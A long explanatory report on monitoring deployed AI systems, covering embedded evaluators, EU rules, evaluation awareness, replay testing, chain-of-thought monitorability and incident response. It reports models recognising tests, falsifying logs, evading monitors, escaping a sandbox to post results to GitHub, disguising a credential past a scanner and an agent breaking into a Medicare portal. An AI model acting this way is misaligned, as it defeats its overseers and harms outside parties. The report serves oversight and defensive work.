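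The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators therefore faced the same problem as a deployer with an automated monitor, but had little time to measure how often the agents were wrong.

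The investigation still produced an account that OpenAI did not write alone. But its timing was a serious limitation, because investigators who came in after July could no longer prevent the incident. An outside observer who already had access in June, and the right to ask which traffic the misbehaviour monitors covered, might have noticed that the monitors were off for these evaluations.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

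On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

Later that month, executives of six companies, including these two, signed a voluntary White House accord. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The companies choose who assesses them.

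#### Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR's earlier access was much more limited. For a pilot review of a 2025 risk report, it received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

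Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

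METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic began before the September commitment, and McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme. It is good evidence of what METR can publish, but not yet of how the embedded programme works.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Its protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, two safeguards that Brundage and colleagues had asked for.

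| Assessor | Subject | Length or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a wider study of the monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer study intended for 2027 |
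| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

These are credible organisations studying worthwhile subjects, but they have less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

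Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that talking to employees helps assessors find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which may well deter employees with something embarrassing to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

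Thezvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task in Amodei's description. OpenAI may add such a check in a later phase, but until then its programme leaves out the part that most resembles supervision.

#### Ordinary use by customers

Neither programme yet lets outsiders monitor ordinary customer use. METR's team at Anthropic may not access customer data, so it apparently cannot read the sessions in which Claude does most of its work for the public. OpenAI's four projects concentrate on training, testing and internal use. Apollo comes closest to routine monitoring, because it will look at behaviour flagged while OpenAI's staff use the models.

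The restriction has good privacy reasons behind it, but it means that a hospital or an insurer can't rely on an embedded evaluator to find out how often a model fails in its own work. The organization still has to read its own sessions or pay someone to read them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that come close to routine monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

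Both duties require continuing observation, but neither requires an outside observer or sets how many sessions to read. The deployer has to work out that number from the harm that failures could cause. Article 26 gives the provider considerable influence over what the deployer looks for. A hospital that had checked Epic's first sepsis model only by Epic's definition of sepsis would probably have missed the model's main weakness. The provider's instructions should be the minimum, and the deployer should add an outcome that it measures itself.

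Article 72 also requires a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance, in the same package that later postponed the high-risk duties. Providers should therefore check the amended article before relying on older advice that mentions a mandatory template.

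The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models. Signatories agree to monitor these models after release and to give independent evaluators free access for that purpose. They also agree to periodic reviews, including an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

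| Rule | Who must act | Continuing or periodic | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Continuing | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Continuing | The same dates |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | Both | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
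| Illinois SB 315 | Developers covered by the law | Periodic: annual audits | 2028 |

An annual audit can't replace continuing observation. If a fault is equally likely to start at any time of year, the next audit is on average six months away. In the earlier example of a service with 500 additional failures a week, an average of about 13,000 would occur before the next audit, compared with about 1,650 under weekly reading.

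However, an annual auditor can check whether the weekly reading was done properly. The auditor could choose five weeks at random, re-read part of each week's sample without seeing the original codes, and compare the results with what the company reported at the time.

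## Whether the system behaves the same when it is observed

A sample of sessions represents the rest only if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Pilots sometimes fly better when someone is watching, and an AI model may also act differently when its input suggests that someone is checking.

Good behaviour under observation can mislead a reviewer in several ways. The model may recognise a test and behave better in it than in routine use. It may behave well only because it assumes someone is always watching. If the developer trains it on what the monitors found, the training may remove the visible signs of a fault without fixing the fault.

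A simple formula shows how much a recognisable test can distort a measured rate. Let *w* be the share of sessions that the model treats as a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those sessions and *b* its rate in all others. The overall rate is

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

Suppose an unwanted behaviour occurs in 0.1% of the sessions a model believes are tests and 2% of the sessions it believes are real. If the model recognises 90% of test sessions, the rate in tests will be 0.29%. If it mistakes only 5% of real sessions for tests, the rate in real use will be 1.9%, more than six times as high. These numbers are invented, but evaluation awareness is common enough in current models to make this a practical problem.

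### Recognising a test

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI noticed that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that a task looked like a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). These thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. To find out where they came from, Apollo and OpenAI ran alignment tests on versions of the model from a stretch of training that rewarded it for solving hard problems and came before any safety training. In one test, the model records a reading above the permitted limit and can falsify the log.

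Over that stretch of training, the share of runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar increase during the later training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also counted a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In the log test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever was judging it. The researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review, and a deployer that searches its logs for the word "test" would miss them.

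Awareness of oversight did not reliably make o3 behave better. In a test about falsifying survey answers, the model increasingly reasoned about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A high rate of awareness therefore makes a test result hard to interpret, since the model's behavior could look either better or worse than it really is.

Newer models mention tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes results from Apollo, which tested Astra for three days before its release. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that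 low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

OpenAI's tests of Astra have drawn a similar objection. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra probably recognised the test, since it reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs. According to OpenAI, most of that reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from spotting the trap. But a model that suspects a rigged task already has a reason to be careful, so Astra's avoidance of the forbidden target is weaker evidence than it appears.

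Anthropic has reported similar trends. It said that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, voiced awareness significantly more often than earlier models. The same month, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was "not always verbalized", so a count based on the chain of thought is a minimum. Measures can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that the model voiced more awareness than its recent predecessors on one measure and less on another, which Anthropic thought was wrong.

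To see whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with it in Claude Opus 4.6. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from a deployer, according to the company's report, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore behave a little worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offered a more innocent explanation, that the model spots misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

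A model can also mistake real work for a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked external software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that it was, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A reviewer who finds "this is probably a simulation" in a live session should therefore flag it, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

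### Tests compared with ordinary use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared tests directly with real use. They collected sessions in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was answering ChatGPT users or taking one of six kinds of test, as well as replayed sessions, in which a model answers real messages from past conversations. They measured awareness of being tested in three ways.

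| Measure | Real use | Replayed sessions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked afterwards, classified the session as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in tests of ability |
| GPT-5.2 reasoned about its grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The first measure shows what a model can tell when asked, not what it considered while working. The other two count only what the model wrote down. The measures still show the same pattern, and the gap between alignment tests and real use is far too large to come from the way one measure works.

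Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or requests to put the answer in a file with a typical test name. The 5% of real sessions that the second copy misclassified came mostly from people who were trying out ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork.

Ordinary traffic has an advantage over staged tests for monitoring because it gives the system no test scenario to recognise. A customer asking for a refund might misspell the product name and add an irrelevant complaint about the courier, details that a tester would have to invent. A deployer that sends invented requests to a live agent loses this advantage unless it copies the form and untidiness of real ones.

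Ordinary traffic seldom contains the situations that matter most. An agent that would misuse an administrator's password can show this only when it comes across one, which may not happen in a year of processing refunds. The developer therefore still has to stage such situations, even though the model may recognise that they are staged.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer can make testing before release more realistic by using past conversations with real users. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifiers. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, which the researchers used to forecast the model's misbehaviour after release. They later checked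 the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations with the released model.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in 7 of the 13.

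The forecasts were less impressive when compared with the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose from differences between the replay software and the live system, which engineers can often fix. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

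Like any random sample, replays seldom catch very rare failures. A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The study also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so an insurer can't assume the forecasts apply to its claims agent. But the insurer can replay its own past sessions before it switches models, if its privacy notice and data agreements allow this.

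#### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the log contains only the results of the tool calls that the old model made. If the new model looks up a different order, the result won't be in the log. Rebuilding every database and website as it was that day is often impractical, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict.

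Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on a sample of about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judging model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to choose the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

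The replay of Astra was less convincing. OpenAI used 54,218 internal coding tasks, and the simulation fooled the judge 42.6% of the time. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Because the original sessions came from a mixture of models, Astra's own rate in real use would be a better baseline.

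OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model voiced awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model was aware and didn't say so. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's tends to reveal less than Sol's, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that OpenAI missed.

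A deployer with a narrow task has an easier job than OpenAI. For a refund agent, the deployer could restore the orders database to its state on the day of each session and disconnect the payment system, so that the new model can still look up anything but can't issue refunds.

### When the model assumes that someone is watching

Ordinary traffic and replays don't help if the model behaves well only because it expects to be caught. OpenAI gives an example from o3's training in which the instructions told the model not to use code for part of a task. The model considered using it anyway, reasoned that "they will see I executed code", and decided to obey. A reviewer who read only the actions would have recorded only that the model followed instructions.

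A model that behaves well because it expects to be caught is harmless as long as it keeps expecting this. OpenAI is concerned that such a model might misbehave when it wrongly concludes that nobody is monitoring, for instance because it is handling data that the customer doesn't want stored. This makes gaps in a deployer's logs more serious, because a model that can tell which sessions the deployer records will behave worst in the unrecorded ones, which the deployer can't sample for review.

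The deployer can make the system less likely to behave differently when observed by keeping mentions of logging out of the model's instructions and using the same set-up for every session. The deployer can also check records that exist whether or not a session was logged. If the payments database shows twice as many excessive refunds from an unlogged channel as from a logged one, and the customers are similar, someone should find out why.

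Models rarely write such reasoning down in real use. After manual review, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of its staff's coding sessions and about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. The reviewers checked only what OpenAI's monitor had flagged, so the true figures could be higher. Even at 0.01%, a service with a million sessions a month would have 100 such sessions each month.

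### Training on what the monitor finds

Developers turn the failures they catch into new tests and improve the next model until it passes. The number of flags may then no longer be a reliable measure of progress.

Suppose a refund agent makes 1,000 errors a month and a monitor flags 900 of them. The developer trains the model on the flagged sessions, and the flags fall to 300 a month. If the monitor still catches 90% of errors, about 330 remain. But if the model has learned to leave out the phrases that revealed its errors, the monitor may now catch only 30%, which would mean all 1,000 remain. The developer can't tell which has happened from the number of flags alone. It could find out by checking sessions against the payments database or by having people read a random sample, provided it has kept both checks out of the training.

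Between a late stage of the o3 training that Apollo and OpenAI studied and the model's release, falsification in the log test fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In March 2026, the researchers were still working on a way to tell which explanation is correct.

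Penalising a model for bad reasoning in its chain of thought is especially risky. Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that this can teach the model to hide the reasoning while the bad behaviour continues. Developers have therefore tried to keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders that score a model's work during training. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic refers to its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought".

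Developers have found it difficult to keep to this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a mistake at OpenAI, which showed graders the chain of thought ("CoT") during some of the reinforcement learning ("RL") for several released models. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the chain of thought in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

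OpenAI found its mistake with software it had built to scan training runs for this problem. The company then found no measurable effect on the graders' scores and little change in how well a monitor could interpret the models' reasoning. Redwood's reviewer, who had seen a draft and discussed it with OpenAI's staff, mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused him.

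The reviewer remained worried about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the graders marked it down only then. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the penalty would have applied to 15 episodes in a million. (Redwood's post gives 150 because of a multiplication error.) In a very large training run, even that might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, and the general measures would hardly change. He put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

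He also warned against focusing too much on this one mistake. A model may reason less openly because it learned from an earlier model's outputs, or because training on its final answers also changed how it reasons.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

OpenAI has quickly become less confident about this. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, found that models that reason for longer are easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make monitoring meaningfully harder. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring. The researcher who presented OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents relied on the same point when critics asked about evasion.

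On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over it. In one test, models must follow an instruction about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

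Most of the loss came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap between the models mostly disappeared. One exception was a set of health questions in which extra information shifted Astra's answers. Its reasoning gave a plausible justification that seemed independent of that information, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the information more often than Sol's did. Across all the tests, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

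OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage without being detected, and Astra sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. A monitor designed for those tests, which had access to the full session, caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI had built it with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing down its reasoning, though the range of such tasks has grown.

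These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, not what it does for ordinary users. OpenAI released Astra partly because it had respected restrictions more than Sol in the alignment tests. But Astra often recognises such tests, and its less readable reasoning makes it harder to tell whether recognising them affected the results. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to its report saying that readers should consider the test results together with these limitations.

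According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend Astra's "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still looking for the cause. It has published many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report the same measure.

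Anthropic judged in May 2026 that Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it then does. This may not hold for other developers' models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning the model doesn't write down.

The chain of thought is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If an agent writes that it will skip the identity check to save time, the reviewer has good reason to look at what it did next, but if it writes nothing of the kind, the reviewer still has to confirm that the check took place. A deployer that lowers the reasoning setting to save money should expect the chain of thought to contain less evidence. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model reasoning for longer could perform as well as a larger one at a low reasoning setting and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute.

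Many deployers never receive the raw chain of thought. To test how much this matters, Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations and graded the replies with and without it. Forecasts of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the chain of thought and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. These were chat sessions, however, and the chain of thought could matter more for an agent whose individual steps all look reasonable.

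## Acting on what is found, with one full cycle worked through

Monitoring makes a system safer only if someone acts on the findings. Continental's landing approaches improved after the airline used its LOSA results to set targets and retrain pilots. Before the first finding arrives, an organisation should decide which results require action, who can restrict or stop the system, and when a routine finding becomes an incident report.

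### Thresholds and the authority to stop

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, convened a group of healthcare leaders to work out how hospitals should monitor AI. The group's minimum, given in IHI's *AI Monitoring*, is to monitor on a fixed schedule, specify the measures and the form of the report, and set thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether the tool should stay in use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* also treats intervention as part of monitoring.

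Take a retailer whose customer-service agent handles 40,000 sessions a week and can issue refunds. The retailer defines a serious failure as one that exposes another customer's data, gives dangerous advice about a product or pays out more than $500 wrongly. Any other breach of policy is an ordinary failure, and about 2% of sessions normally contain one. Reviewers read 300 random sessions a week, along with some chosen for other reasons. The retailer could agree on these rules before launch:

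| Finding | Who acts | First action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed serious failure, from any source | Duty manager | Switch off the function involved and search the log for similar cases | One hour |
| A serious failure that nobody can confine to one function | Head of customer service | Stop the agent | One hour |
| 14 or more ordinary failures in the 300 random sessions | Product manager | Look for a common cause | Two working days |
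| Fewer than 300 random sessions read | Head of the review team | Report the shortfall beside the results | Same week |
| A new model | Head of the review team | Restart the count and triple the random sample for two weeks | Day of the change |

The limit of 14 comes from a three-sigma control chart. At the normal rate, reviewers would find an average of six ordinary failures a week, and would find 14 or more by chance about once in six years. The retailer acts on a single serious failure because waiting for a second could let hundreds more happen. One case in 300 random sessions is consistent with roughly 3 to 740 serious failures a week.

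The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's digital intelligence agency, advises large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from their use of AI. Some hospitals instead share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional, according to IHI. An organisation can do both. Three people with different knowledge are more likely to work out what went wrong, but they may need a meeting before they can stop the model, so one person on duty should be able to stop it without asking the others, and should not be blamed if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

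That authority is of little use if the retailer can't manage without the agent. At six minutes a session, replacing it would take 4,000 staff hours a week, or about 100 people. If 5% of sessions involve refunds, five people could take those over. The engineers should therefore build the agent so that someone can switch off each function separately.

### From a finding to an incident report

A reviewer should open an incident report when a serious failure is confirmed, or when a finding suggests that someone outside the organisation is at risk, even if no one has complained. The reviewer should not need permission from the team that runs the system, because that team may prefer to wait.

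OpenAI has been accused of waiting too long to disclose an incident. After a group of its agents attacked a German wiki, the company confirmed the attack only when Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. It also said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). That may be true, but a company can set its own standard before the industry has one.

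### One quarter at the retailer

Each week, the retailer's reviewers read 600 sessions. They choose 300 at random from the whole log, 200 from those the automated monitor flagged, and 100 from about 1,000 high-stakes sessions, such as large refunds and complaints about injuries. At six minutes per session, the reading takes 60 hours. The team estimates the overall failure rate using only the 300 sessions chosen at random from the whole log.

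Suppose the first week's random sample contains no serious failure. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 400 a week. After 13 such weeks, reviewers will have read 3,900 random sessions, and this upper limit falls to about 31 a week if the system has not changed. The limit is lower for high-stakes sessions, where failures could do the most damage. If reviewers find no serious failure in 1,300 of those sessions over the quarter, the limit for that group is about two a week.

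#### A new model in week 7

At the start of week 7, the developer replaces the model. By then, reviewers have read 1,800 random sessions without finding a serious failure, so the limit for the old model is about 67 a week. They have read no sessions from the new model, and its limit after one ordinary week would be 400.

The retailer needs the current failure rate to decide whether to keep the agent running, and an average over the whole quarter could understate it. If the team keeps counting and reports 31 a week at the end of the quarter, the figure will still be correct as an average, since it allows about 400 serious failures in the quarter's 520,000 sessions. But all 400 could have happened in the seven weeks after the update, which would make the current rate 57 a week.

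The team therefore restarts the count and reads 900 random sessions a week for two weeks, which takes another 60 hours each week. In week 7 it finds no serious failures but 32 ordinary ones. The control limit for a sample of 900 is 31, so the product manager has to investigate. With the usual 300 sessions, the same failure rate would have produced about 11 failures, too few to prompt an investigation.

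Nineteen of the 32 failures have the same cause. When the payment tool returns "pending", the new model tells customers that their refund has been issued. The old model interpreted "pending" correctly. No money has gone to the wrong person, so the duty manager leaves refunds on while an engineer rewrites the tool's message and tests it on the sessions that failed. Reviewers find another 34 ordinary failures in week 8, and the correction goes live at the start of week 9.

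| Weeks | System | Random sessions read | Ordinary failures | Serious failures found | Serious failures still possible each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Old model | 1,800 | 36 (2.0%) | 0 | 67 |
| 7–8 | New model | 1,800 | 66 (3.7%) | 0 | 67 |
| 9–13 | New model, corrected tool message | 1,500 | 31 (2.1%) | 0 | 80 |

The correction also changed the system, so a strict count restarts in week 9 and the quarter ends with a limit of 80. The team could argue that a clearer message about pending refunds can't cause serious failures, and combine weeks 7 to 13, which would give 3,300 sessions and a limit of 36. The argument is reasonable here, but the quarterly report should state it, and someone outside the product team should agree.

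#### Telling the people who need to know

During weeks 7 and 8, the new model caused roughly 1,300 more ordinary failures than the old one would have. The retailer can find them without reading every session, by searching the log for sessions in which the tool returned "pending" and the agent said the refund had been issued. It can then write to those customers with the correct date.

The customer-service staff also need a short account of the fault, because they have probably been answering calls about missing refunds. If they reported the problem before the reviewers found it, the retailer should tell them what it did with their reports, as airlines tell pilots the results of a LOSA.

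To reproduce the fault, the developer needs the model version, the instructions, the tool's output and the agent's reply, with customers' details removed. The retailer should hold back some of its examples to test any fix the developer announces.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI went through a similar cycle in 2026 when it paused internal use of its long-running model. In one evaluation before the pause, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and submitted the results to GitHub. On another task, it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and told the user it was doing so.

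After several such incidents, OpenAI paused access. It added the monitor that follows whole sessions, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring limited access.

OpenAI detected the problems by monitoring a model that few people could use, and the small scale also made it easier to pause access. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say when the incidents happened, how long it took to pause access, or whether a person or software noticed first, so outsiders can't tell whether it lost any time. The GitHub submission shows how little time there can be to respond. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. The submitted result was harmless,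 and even useful to those participants, but if the submission had contained a customer's file, the file would have been just as hard to get back.

Under the new arrangement, when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. This deals quickly with false alarms, but the user also wants the task finished, so a deployer who copies the arrangement may want a second person to approve the more serious cases.

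A severity scale should take account of what nearly happened as well as what did, because an action that fails once may work the next time. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the actions the monitor missed included a command to kill every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the case low in severity.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to act on a breach in Australia. In June 2026, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine during internal training and evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

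Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
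| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 1.5 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. No live monitor had led it to act in June. Services Australia had not detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

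Detection therefore failed for the first 54 days, and escalation failed for the next 29, when OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the portal's owner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

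OpenAI then sent the email to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. A phone call to the agency's security team might have saved a day and a half. The portal stayed online with the weakness for 88 days, 83 of them before OpenAI sent its email. Anyone else who found the weakness during those 88 days could have used it.

Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. That was defensible if impact means lost data, but an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, and the AI Safety Institute would want to know. An escalation rule should list the kinds of event that someone must report immediately, whatever damage they caused. Services Australia's security chief explained that the initial effort had gone into verifying the breach, limiting it and searching for more. A prepared contact list would let one person notify the other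 agencies while the technical staff keep working.

OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Kwon credited the new alarms with allowing OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. The company has also lowered its threshold for warning others. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, it now says "We err on the side of notification" when a model's activity exposes a possible security weakness, even if the information may have been public anyway. This will produce some unnecessary warnings, but they harm the recipient much less than three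 months with an open weakness.

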